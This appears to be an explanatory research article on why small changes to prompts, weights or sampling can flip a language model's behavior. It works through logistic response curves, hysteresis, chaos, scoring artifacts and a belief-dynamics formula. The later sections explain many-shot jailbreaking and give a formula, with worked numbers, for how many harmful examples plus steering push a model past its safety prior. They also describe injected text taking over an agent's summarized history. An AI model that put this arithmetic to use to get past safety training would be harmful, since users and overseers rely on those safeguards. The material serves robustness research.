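# When tiny changes in evidence flip the behavior of a learned system

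## What it means for a small change to flip behavior

A learned system is a program whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Examples include image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Most small changes to a learned system's input alter its behavior slightly or not at all, but occasionally one has a large effect. A chatbot that refused a request may comply once the prompt includes a few more examples, or a classifier may name a different object after a change to the image too faint for a person to notice. A knife-edge region is a set of inputs, contexts or weights where a change that is small on a stated scale moves the system from one kind of behavior to another.

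### From text to a chosen token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate the arithmetic with a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

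A separate procedure, the decoder, selects the next token. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token, so this agent always looks up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five escalates the case. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, controls how random the draw is. The lookup has an 87% chance at a temperature of 0.5, but only 45% at 2. The system then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. One different draw can therefore lead to a different tool call and a different outcome for the customer, even with the same weights.

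The margin is the gap between the top two logits, here 1.15. Under greedy decoding, changing either logit by 0.1 would not change this agent's choice, but it could if the margin were 0.05. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the system favors two outcomes equally. Near it, even hardware rounding differences can change the outcome. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where two options nearly tie.

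People change a model's behavior mainly through its prompt or its weights. In-context learning is a change in behavior that comes from examples or other text in the prompt, with the weights fixed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 sample answers typical of a narcissist into a prompt and measured how likely the next answer was to match. As they added examples, the probability rose slowly at first, then fastest around 50%, then leveled off. Removing the examples restores the original behavior.

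Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry into every later conversation. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions to stop hints such as "I believe the answer is B" from influencing their answers. All four training methods they tried reduced the hints' influence on questions that were not in the training data.

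### Response curves and log-odds

The control variable is the quantity an experimenter varies, such as the number of examples in the prompt or the share of bad data in a training set. A response curve plots the probability of a behavior against this variable. The threshold is the value of the variable at which the probability reaches 50%, and the width is the range over which the probability rises from 10% to 90%.

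Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured such curves on 44 open models. Each question described a physical situation and a tool and asked whether using the tool was wise. A fixed rule scored the case for acting from −3 to +3, based on how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10 on this scale, so the first needed a much stronger case before it favored Yes. A curve's location is also separate from its steepness. When the researchers trained four models to act more readily, the threshold moved with no significant change in the slope.

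Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), are the natural scale for this kind of measurement. They equal zero at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. For a choice between two tokens sampled at temperature 1, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. Log-odds also suit reasoning about evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after new evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does. Bigelow and colleagues model in-context learning as this kind of sum and convert the total x back into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−x).

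The logistic curve shows why the same change in evidence can have a large effect or one too small to notice. Each row below adds one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.72.

| Log-odds before and after | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −6 | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −0.5 to +0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24.5 |
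| +2 to +3 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |

A push centered on the threshold moves the behavior from 38% to 62%. The same push starting at −7 moves it from about one case in 1,100 to one in 400, which is too small a change to notice in a few dozen runs. Seven pushes of that size would bring the behavior from −7 to an even chance.

The same formula puts the 10% point at −2.197 and the 90% point at +2.197, so the transition is 4.39 units wide. How abrupt it looks depends on how many units each step of the control variable adds. Going from 10% to 90% takes about nine examples if each example in a prompt adds half a unit, and more than four hundred if each adds a hundredth of a unit. Temperature also changes the width because it divides the logits. A temperature of 0.5 halves the width measured in logits, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero, so a smooth change in the scores looks like a sudden switch.

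Real response curves may not be logistic, and a fitted threshold and width are only as reliable as the measurements around them. In the data of Dong and colleagues, the rate of Yes answers jumps between scores of −1 and 0 and stays flat on either side, and a plain step predicts new answers as well as the logistic curve does. For 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined thresholds, the measured rate never reaches 50%, so the stated threshold comes from the fitted curve rather than from an observed crossing.

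All four rows of the table lie on a single curve. The steepness of a curve doesn't determine how likely users are to reach its steep part. A system can have a very sharp threshold that ordinary use never approaches, or a gentle one that thousands of users reach every day.

### Stating the scale

Whether a change to a prompt is "tiny" is better judged against ordinary variation in wording than by counting altered words, since one word can reverse the prompt's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Larger paraphrases also changed more answers. Asked whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed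 about 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%.

The same prompt can give different results because of random sampling. The stochastic floor is the rate at which two identical runs differ for this reason. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a model its own output for 30 steps and found that about 35% of pairs of identical runs ended in different groups of texts. Such loops compound small differences, and a single decision is usually steadier. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one run's verdict on whether a model refused or complied matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

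Rerunning a prompt captures only part of the ordinary variation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared reruns with harmless rewordings of the same request, and for one small Llama model the rewordings moved the score by about 58 times as much. A researcher who compares an edit only with reruns will therefore find many effects that any rewording would have produced.

A system's behavior flips when its decision changes category, such as from approve to reject or from comply to refuse. Different wording for the same decision does not count. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) accordingly defines the flip rate as the share of cases where the decision differs between two versions of a prompt. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses real changes that leave the favored answer the same, such as a fall in that answer's probability from 95% to 85%.

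Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, a consistent bias. Yet this change flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the logits had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 units. If the logits followed a bell curve with that spread, centered on the decision boundary, a half-unit shift would flip only about one answer in a hundred. A low flip rate may therefore mean that a cue has no effect on the system, or that it has an effect but few cases are close enough to the boundary for the answer to change.

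*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) asked a Qwen model for the force on an object moving in a circle and varied the temperature of the track wall, which has no bearing on the answer. The model gave the same wrong figure every time, so the flip rate was zero, but the probability it assigned to the right figure changed with the wall's temperature.

### Justified and unjustified flips

A flip on slight evidence can be correct. A reasoner at 50/50 should change its choice when a small piece of relevant evidence arrives. Dong and colleagues include a test question about using a humidifier in a very dry room. If the room is instead "dangerously wet", the right answer changes from Yes to No, though the prompt differs by two words, and a model that kept its answer would be wrong. *JevOut* (2026), a study of added context, draws on an older distinction between invariance tests, where the answer should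 stay the same, and directional tests, where it should move in a particular direction. Which test applies depends on whether the new material changes the correct answer.

At the other extreme, some changes carry no relevant information, such as a rounding error or the order of candidates in a list. An applicant's name is the textbook example, though recent evidence that names flip decisions is thin. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. By contrast, being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger. Basu and Chakraborty likewise found that name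 and identity swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions across 11 models, compared with roughly 5% for changes to punctuation or a single synonym. These results do not show that the models are unbiased in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group shifted responses in only partly overlapping ways, so a null result for names is weak evidence about dialect.

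Between these extremes the distinction is harder to apply. Take a cue that is relevant but very weak, worth a tenth of a unit of log-odds. If a system starts at −0.05, the cue moves it to +0.05, its probability rises from 48.8% to 51.2%, and its choice reverses under greedy decoding. That flip is justified. It also does little harm if it turns out wrong, provided the two possible errors are about equally bad, because the options were nearly level to begin with. But if the same cue moved the system from −2 to +2, or from 12% to 88%, the system would be treating the cue as forty times stronger than it is. A cue's relevance is therefore not enough to justify a flip. The shift in log-odds also has to match the strength of the evidence, and a record of final choices does not show whether it did.

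The other awkward case is a cue that correlates with something relevant. Basu and Chakraborty describe a model that rated a company BUY when the analysis came from "JP Morgan's top analyst" and HOLD when it came from a retail investor's blog, with identical revenue, growth and share valuation. They class the credential as irrelevant, and swaps of this type flipped 22.6% of the finance decisions they tested. That classification is open to dispute, because good credentials do go with better analysis on average. The credential is relevant only if it adds information to the rest of the prompt. It adds none if the decision should rest on the stated figures alone, and the flip is then unjustified. If the analyst's own judgment is part of the evidence, some movement is reasonable, and the dispute is about how much.

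The same cue can also be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. A patient's sex matters when a doctor suspects ovarian cancer but not for many other decisions about care, so the medical dataset that Yang and colleagues reanalyzed leaves out sex-specific conditions.

Training that ignores this distinction can remove good sensitivity along with bad. Only 239 of the 1,213 hints in the training data of Gupta and colleagues named the correct option. That is about 20%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing on a four-option question, so a model could ignore these hints without losing accuracy. A hint from a knowledgeable user is more reliable, but after the training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models were less swayed by hints overall but no better at telling which ones to trust.

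An engineer or a regulator who knows that a flip is unjustified would still want to know how such a small change caused it, how often ordinary prompts, inputs and training runs come close enough to the boundary for a flip to happen, and whether any measurement could predict the flip before it happens.

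## Steep curves, true bifurcations and measurement artifacts

Researchers use "tipping point" and "phase transition" for several kinds of abrupt change that have different causes. Some reverse as soon as the control variable returns to its old value, and others do not. A few come entirely from how the experimenter scores the results. All of them can produce a steep response curve, so telling them apart requires further tests.

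### Five kinds of abrupt change

A smooth crossover is a steep but continuous change, and the logistic curve is the standard example. Near the threshold, half a step has about half the effect of a full step. The change reverses along the same path, so restoring the old setting restores the old behavior.

A hard threshold turns a continuous score into a category. A lender that requires a credit score of 600 accepts an applicant at 600 and rejects one at 599, although the two are almost equally risky. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a tiny change can switch the output when the top two logits are nearly equal. The jump disappears when a researcher plots the logits instead of the chosen token.

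A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the states a dynamical system can settle into. A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its current one, such as a pendulum or a chatbot that reads its own earlier replies. Some bifurcations produce hysteresis, a dependence on history in which the system switches back at a different setting from the one where it switched forward.

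In physics, phase transitions occur in systems with a very large number of interacting parts, such as boiling water. Suppose N parts always act together, all in state A or all in state B, and each part adds c − 1 to the log-odds of A, where c is the control variable. The threshold is at c = 1 for any N, but the width is 4.39/N, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.00044 for ten thousand. The change becomes a true jump only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of parts goes to infinity.

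Chaos is the rapid growth of small differences in a system that contains no randomness. The difference between two nearly identical copies grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.3, a difference of one part in ten billion reaches one part in a hundred after about 61 steps. Making the initial difference a million times smaller delays this by only about 46 steps. Chaos does not require a threshold, because a chaotic system is this sensitive almost everywhere along its path.

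The categories can overlap. Freezing is a phase transition that also shows hysteresis, since very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. A bifurcation can also mark the parameter value at which chaos begins.

### A worked example with two switching points

The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ describes one of the simplest systems with hysteresis. Here x is the state, r is the control variable, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The state settles where that rate is zero, so r = x³ − x. For any r between −0.385 and +0.385, three values of x satisfy this condition. The highest and lowest are stable, so a system close to either one moves toward it. The middle value is unstable and separates their basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each one. At r = 0, the stable states are −1 and +1, and the boundary is at 0.

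The figure of 0.385 comes from the slope of x³ − x, which is 3x² − 1. The slope is zero at x = −0.577 and x = +0.577, where r equals +0.385 and −0.385 respectively. At each of these points, called folds, a stable state merges with the unstable one and both vanish.

Suppose r starts at −0.5 and rises slowly. The state x begins at −1.19 and rises with r, but it is still negative when r passes zero. At r = +0.385, the stable state that x has been following vanishes, and x jumps from −0.577 to +1.155. When r falls again, x stays positive past +0.385 and drops from +0.577 to −1.155 only when r reaches −0.385.

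| r | x while r rises | x while r falls | Logistic curve, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 | 0.7% |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | +0.79 | 4.7% |
| 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 50% |
| +0.3 | −0.79 | +1.13 | 95.3% |
| +0.5 | +1.19 | +1.19 | 99.3% |

The last column is the curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−10r)), which is also steep, rising from 10% to 90% as r goes from −0.22 to +0.22. But it has a single threshold, at r = 0, and r alone determines p, whereas in the fold system x can be either positive or negative at r = 0.3.

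A tiny change can flip the fold system either by moving r past a fold or by pushing x across the boundary while r stays fixed. For a system in the lower state, the push has to be 1.0 at r = 0, 0.45 at r = 0.3, and only 0.11 at r = 0.38, so the same push can flip the system at one value of r but not at another.

### Three tests

Moving the control variable slowly up and then down shows whether a system has one switching point or two, provided the system keeps its state from one setting to the next. If the sweep is too fast, even a system with only one stable state lags behind it, and the lag can look like hysteresis. Repeating the sweep more slowly shrinks this lag toward zero, whereas the gap in the fold example shrinks toward 0.77, the distance between the folds. Noise can narrow the gap further, because random fluctuations can push the state over the boundary before the control variable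 reaches the fold. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026), a modeling study, treats the switching points seen in a sweep as separate from the folds because they also depend on the sweep and on the rule for reading out a decision.

One way to test for a phase transition is to make the system larger and see whether the width of the transition shrinks relative to the threshold. The relative width is more useful than the absolute width because the threshold may move with size. For a language model, "larger" could mean more parameters, a longer text or more agents working together, so anyone claiming a phase transition has to specify which.

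Another test is to push the system briefly at a fixed setting and see whether its old behavior returns. If the system has only a smooth crossover, it does. A system with two basins also recovers from a small push, more slowly the closer it is to a fold, but it stays in the new state if the push carries it across the boundary between the basins. The experimenter has to remove the push completely, because any part that remains could keep the behavior changed even without a second basin.

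| Kind of change | Slow sweep up, then down | Larger system | Brief push, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth crossover | One threshold | No general rule for the width | Returns |
| Hard threshold on a score | One threshold | Width is zero at any size | Returns |
| Fold bifurcation | Two switching points | The gap need not close | Stays if the push crossed the boundary |
| Phase transition | One or two, depending on the type | Relative width shrinks toward zero | Depends on the type |
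| Chaos | Detailed path does not repeat | No general rule | The difference grows |

### Where a language model keeps its past

A language model with fixed weights computes its next-token probabilities from the text in front of it. If a researcher tests fresh prompts containing 0 to 128 examples, first in rising and then in falling order, the two curves will match apart from sampling and rounding, so even a steep curve has no hysteresis. History can matter only if something carries over from one step to the next, such as earlier replies in a conversation, notes that an agent has saved, or the weights themselves if training continues. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports path-dependent outcomes in preference training, which changes the weights.

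Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, used the push-and-release test on models as they wrote. Driving a single neuron made one model multiply when it should have added, and driving a neuron in another model made it answer in Chinese instead of English. After Liu stopped driving the neurons, multiplication continued in only 8 to 33% of cases, but Chinese continued in 83 to 100%. The Chinese text already written was enough to keep the model answering in Chinese, so this persistence need not reflect a second stable state inside the network. When Liu left the neuron alone and gave the model an answer that already began in Chinese, it continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of the 12 when the answer had its normal opening.

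*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a similar test within a single pass through a network's layers. The researchers added a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity toward some behavior, and then subtracted it at a later layer. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector before a late layer (about 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model) removed the effect, so the effect depended on the vector still being present until then.

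### How far an inserted passage moves a text loop

When a model keeps reading its own output, the text so far is a state that carries over from one step to the next. Kaplanski measured how much inserted text it takes to permanently change the course of such a loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a short continuation of a starting text, a program appended it, and the model continued from there, for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8. At step 15 the program inserted between 20 and 400 tokens from late in a different run, so that the passage resembled text the loop might have produced. Kaplanski ran the loop 200 times for each insertion length.

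To compare endings, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each run into a list of numbers representing their content and sorted these lists into 12 clusters. A run counted as switched if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting text. Two undisturbed runs with the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, which is the loop's stochastic floor.

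| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over the floor, in points | Jumped at once and ended in that new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Half of the runs switched at a dose of about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Three methods of estimating this half-effect dose gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the starting texts came from only five families, and the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242 tokens. The term "half-effect" also makes the effect sound larger than it is, since 50% is only about 15 percentage points above the floor. The curve rises gradually and flattens out near 67%, so it never reaches 90% and has no width in the sense used so far.

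Switching rates differed greatly between kinds of text, which the average does not show. In an earlier trial with ten runs per kind of text at each dose, switching with philosophical texts rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, while with emotional texts it never passed 40%. Content also mattered, since off-topic paragraphs left switching at 22 to 26% at every dose from 20 to 400 tokens.

Most runs that changed cluster did not stay in the new one. At the 400-token dose, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately after the insertion. By the end, 32 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to their original cluster and 24 had moved to another.

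How long the effect lasted depended heavily on how much text the loop kept. The main version kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted passage was gone within 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history, the share of runs that jumped and were still outside their original cluster at the end rose from about 36% to 53% at 400 tokens, and it was 79% at 1,500 tokens. Fewer runs stayed in the cluster they had first jumped to. That share reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, then fell to 32% at 2,000 and rose to 41% at 3,000. The dip seems to come mostly from stopping at step 30. When Kaplanski let the runs continue for another 50 steps, the three figures were 53%, 46% and 46%.

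These results do not show that the full-history loop has two basins, because the inserted passage stayed in the prompt to the end of the run, and a model that keeps reading a passage can be expected to keep responding to it. In a smaller experiment that came closer to removing this influence, Kaplanski showed the model the passage for one step, then deleted it and kept only the model's reply. At a dose of 80 tokens, 40% of runs switched, and at 200 tokens, 36% did. With 50 runs per dose, neither figure is clearly above the 35% floor. When the passage stayed in the text, the rates were 54% and 70%.

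In two other loops, each reply replaced the whole text instead of extending it. Inserting a passage there switched 90 to 98% of runs, but this isn't evidence of extreme fragility because the passage became the new text. When Kaplanski showed the passage to the model for one step without saving it, 12 to 32% of runs switched. Similarly, if an agent regularly replaces its history with a summary, untrusted text that gets into the summary can displace everything else, even if it would have had little influence as one passage among many.

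The doses come from one small model. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, showed the same broad differences between the loops, but Kaplanski did not measure the half-effect dose in it. The clusters group texts by content, so a switch between clusters may be a change of subject rather than a change from safe to unsafe behavior. An evaluator could use the same design to study a more consequential outcome, such as which tool an agent calls.

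### Literal folds and chaos

Recurrent neural networks, which carry a set of numbers from each step to the next, were an early example of learned systems with literal bifurcations. Even a single unit can have one if its next state is tanh(wx + b), where x is the current state, w is the feedback strength, b is an input, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For w between 0 and 1, the unit has one stable state for every input. At w = 2, it has two stable states whenever b is between −0.53 and +0.53, with a fold at each end of that range. Training that raises w past 1 therefore gives the unit a memory. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, notes that large random networks become chaotic when the feedback passes a critical strength.

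Jones found both folds and chaos in loops built from released language models. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers, 896 of them in the smallest model Jones used. In ordinary generation, the system picks one token and feeds its list back in. Jones instead fed back the average of the lists for the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, as some recent reasoning methods do. This made the loop deterministic. The prompt stayed fixed and each average replaced the previous one, so no text accumulated. The control variables were the temperature and the strength of a steering vector.

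In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, one loop settles into repeating the words "is it". As the steering strength rises to 0.0628, this stable loop merges with an unstable loop and both vanish, as at the folds of the cubic equation. Just past the fold, the system still lingers near where the stable loop was. Jones used the model's derivatives to calculate how many rounds it would linger, and got 144 at a distance of 0.000003 past the fold and 14 at 0.0001, both of which matched the measured counts. Jones then made 48 forecasts for four other folds before running the trials, and 42 were within one round of the measured count.

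Jones also ran a version of the two-way sweep, starting the loop at each setting from where it had ended at a neighboring one. Using these sweeps and runs from four fixed starting points, Jones found two families of stable loops at 9,675 of 49,152 settings, or about a fifth. A computer-assisted proof shows that two stable loops coexist at one setting. One produces "is it" and the other produces a blank line followed by "The existence", and which one appears depends only on where the system starts.

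At other settings the loop is chaotic, and rounding errors are enough to change its output. A graphics processor rounds slightly differently depending on how many requests it handles together. When Jones changed only that number, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in 7 of 192 repeating ones. When the calculations had the same size and shape, repeated runs agreed to the last digit. Kaplanski's 35% floor has a different cause. That loop draws its tokens at random, so its runs would diverge even without chaos.

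Chaos inside a system does not always reach its output. Jones found 182 chaotic cases along one line of settings. In 65 of them, the underlying probabilities never settled, but the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps, so someone reading the text would have seen nothing unusual.

The effects extend beyond one small model. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 conventional models, and the steered 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model was chaotic at about a fifth of the settings scanned. However, Jones's folds and proofs do not carry over to ordinary generation, which is a different system because the text grows and the model commits to one token at a time.

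### When the scoring creates the cliff

An abrupt change can also come from the way a test counts success. Suppose a model must produce a 20-token answer, the grader accepts only a perfect answer, and each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^20. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 passes 12% of the time and one with 0.99 passes 82% of the time, so a steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

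Longer answers make this effect look even more like a phase transition. For 20-token answers, the pass rate goes from 10% to 90% as per-token accuracy rises from 0.891 to 0.995. For 100-token answers, it does so between 0.977 and 0.999, a range about a fifth as wide. But the curve has the same shape, only on a smaller scale. Measured by per-token error rate, the threshold falls from 3.4% to 0.69%, and the range is about three times the threshold in both cases.

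The cliff still matters when the whole answer must be right, as with a password or a program that has to run, but it isn't evidence that something abrupt happened inside the model. Averaging, by contrast, can hide abrupt changes. If each prompt has its own hard threshold and the thresholds are spread out, the average over many prompts is a smooth curve.

Arithmetic of this kind was central to a debate about "emergent abilities" that began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that language models did poorly on some tasks until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that much of the apparent jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that graded measures showed smoother progress. The models in that debate are long out of date, and researchers have since looked for sharp transitions along other control variables. Nakaishi and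 colleagues, for example, varied the sampling temperature in 2024. Some researchers now also record what goes wrong before the final score drops.

Song and Cai (2026) do both in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. They gave software agents tasks in three simulated settings: moving objects between containers, finding a way through locked rooms, and chaining tools together. They varied the number of facts to keep track of (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how much each action depended on those facts (four levels). In the object-moving task, with 100 attempts per combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 facts and never with 20 or more. A finer scan put its threshold at about 14 facts. The same procedure gave thresholds of 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini.

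The agents kept an explicit record of the state of the world, which Song and Cai compared with the true state at every step. In 71 to 78% of failed runs near the boundary, the record went seriously wrong before the first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The agents were mostly choosing actions that made sense given their record, but the record no longer matched the world.

Song and Cai use "phase transition" to describe their grid and expressly do not claim a transition in the thermodynamic limit, which their data would not support. They report how the threshold differs between models but not whether its relative width shrinks as any measure of size increases. Each attempt also starts afresh, so a two-way sweep could not reveal any dependence on history. The main grid doubles the number of facts at each step, which can make a fairly gradual decline look abrupt. The choice of task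 also favors sharp results, since Song and Cai selected the object-moving task for their main experiments partly because success in a pilot had dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighboring levels of dependency.

A sharp drop in success can come from accumulated errors as well as from a limit on how much an agent can track. They argue that accumulated errors would make success decline gradually, but for a task that needs 40 correct steps in a row, a reliability of 99.9% per step gives 96% success, while 99% gives 67%, 95% gives 13% and 90% gives 1.5%. The record fails before invalid actions appear, but this does not settle the matter, since accumulating mistakes in the record would also come first. Plotting the accuracy of each update against the number of facts would be more informative. A sudden fall at around 14 facts would suggest a tracking limit, while a steady decline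 would suggest compounding errors.

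## Switching as evidence builds up in the prompt

As a prompt fills with examples of a behavior, a language model can go from almost never showing the behavior to showing it nearly every time. When each prompt is fresh, the change is smooth and no hidden memory carries over from earlier prompts, so a formula based on the prompt's contents can in principle locate the threshold. Bigelow and colleagues derived such a formula, which they call a belief-dynamics model. A "belief" here is a probability inferred from the language model's answers.

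The formula matters for safety because of many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024. An attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, and once the prompt is long enough, the model begins to give harmful answers too.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a prompt x contains N questions, each answered as a certain persona would answer it, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues compare two explanations for the examples: the persona, c, and its absence, c′. By Bayes' rule,

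log-odds of c = ln(p(c)/p(c′)) + ln(p(x|c)/p(x|c′)).

The prior log-odds, b = ln(p(c)/p(c′)), describe the model's tendency before any examples. The value of b is negative for behavior that training has suppressed. The other term is the evidence from the examples.

They calculate the evidence by assuming that each answer a concept fails to predict lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All N answers fit the persona, so they leave the log-likelihood of c unchanged and lower that of c′ by N times this amount. Under this assumption, the evidence for c over c′ grows in proportion to N.

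Real language models gain less from each additional example. Earlier studies found that the error in predicting the nth answer falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding these terms over N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α). The belief-dynamics model uses this total as the evidence. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples supply only twice the evidence. Bayes' rule does not require evidence to grow more slowly as examples accumulate, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a study of in-context learning, describes a controlled task in which it grows linearly with the number of examples.

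The formula also covers activation steering. To build a steering vector, the researchers subtract a model's average internal activity on ordinary answers from its average activity on the persona's answers. They then add m times this vector at one layer. If the network represents the persona along a single straight direction, each unit of m adds a fixed amount, a, to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior while the examples supply evidence. Together,

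log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

The logistic function then converts the log-odds into a probability, p.

One equation in the published derivation has an extra minus sign in front of the log-odds, which would make p fall as examples accumulate. The derivation's starting definition and final result both have the sign used here.

At the threshold N*, the log-odds are zero, so

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

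This applies when am + b is negative. Otherwise the behavior already has a probability of at least 50% without any examples.

### A worked example

If b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, then N* without steering is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. A steering shift of +1.5 lowers it to (4.5/1.5)² = 9.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with a shift of +1.5 |
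|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 82% |
| 25 | +1.5 | 82% | 95% |
| 36 | +3 | 95% | 98.9% |

Without steering, the probability passes 10% at about 6 examples and 90% at about 30. This change is gradual, since even at the threshold one more example raises the probability only from 50% to 54.6%. It looks more sudden on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use for the number of examples. The discount spreads the change over more examples. With α = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be 4 examples, and the probability would rise from 10% to 90% between 2.5 and 5.5 examples.

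A stronger prior against the behavior delays the switch but makes it more abrupt relative to the length of the prompt. With b = −12, the threshold rises to 64 examples, and the probability of the behavior climbs from 10% to 90% between about 43 and 90 examples. The prompt has to grow by a factor of 2.1 to cross that range, compared with 4.6 when b was −6. Someone who tested this model with up to 16 examples would see the behavior about once in 400 answers and might conclude it was safe.

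The formula also magnifies estimation errors. When α is 0.5, N* depends on the square of b, so an estimate of b that is 10% too large makes the predicted threshold 21% too high.

### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using five sets of 1,000 questions. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was Yes to half the questions and No to the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would have matched the persona only half the time.

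They tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, each with a range of steering strengths. For every combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random selections of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and dataset, each time leaving out about three neighboring steering strengths and then predicting the results at those strengths.

The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama. The correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The threshold correlations are more informative, because many of the probabilities lie on the flat parts of the curve, where it is easy to predict a value near 0% or 100%. But a correlation does not measure how many examples a typical prediction was off by.

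This was also mostly a test of interpolation, because the fits already included data from the same model, persona and prompt lengths at nearby steering strengths. The results therefore support using a few measurements to fill in the rest of a response curve, but they don't show that anyone could predict the threshold for an untested behavior or a new model.

The formula also describes only averages, so individual prompts may switch more abruptly or at different lengths. It allows only two alternatives. The researchers tested a task with three answer labels, in which the model had to learn a scrambled labeling of financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the choice was still between the normal labeling and one scrambled version. The correlation on that task was 0.96.

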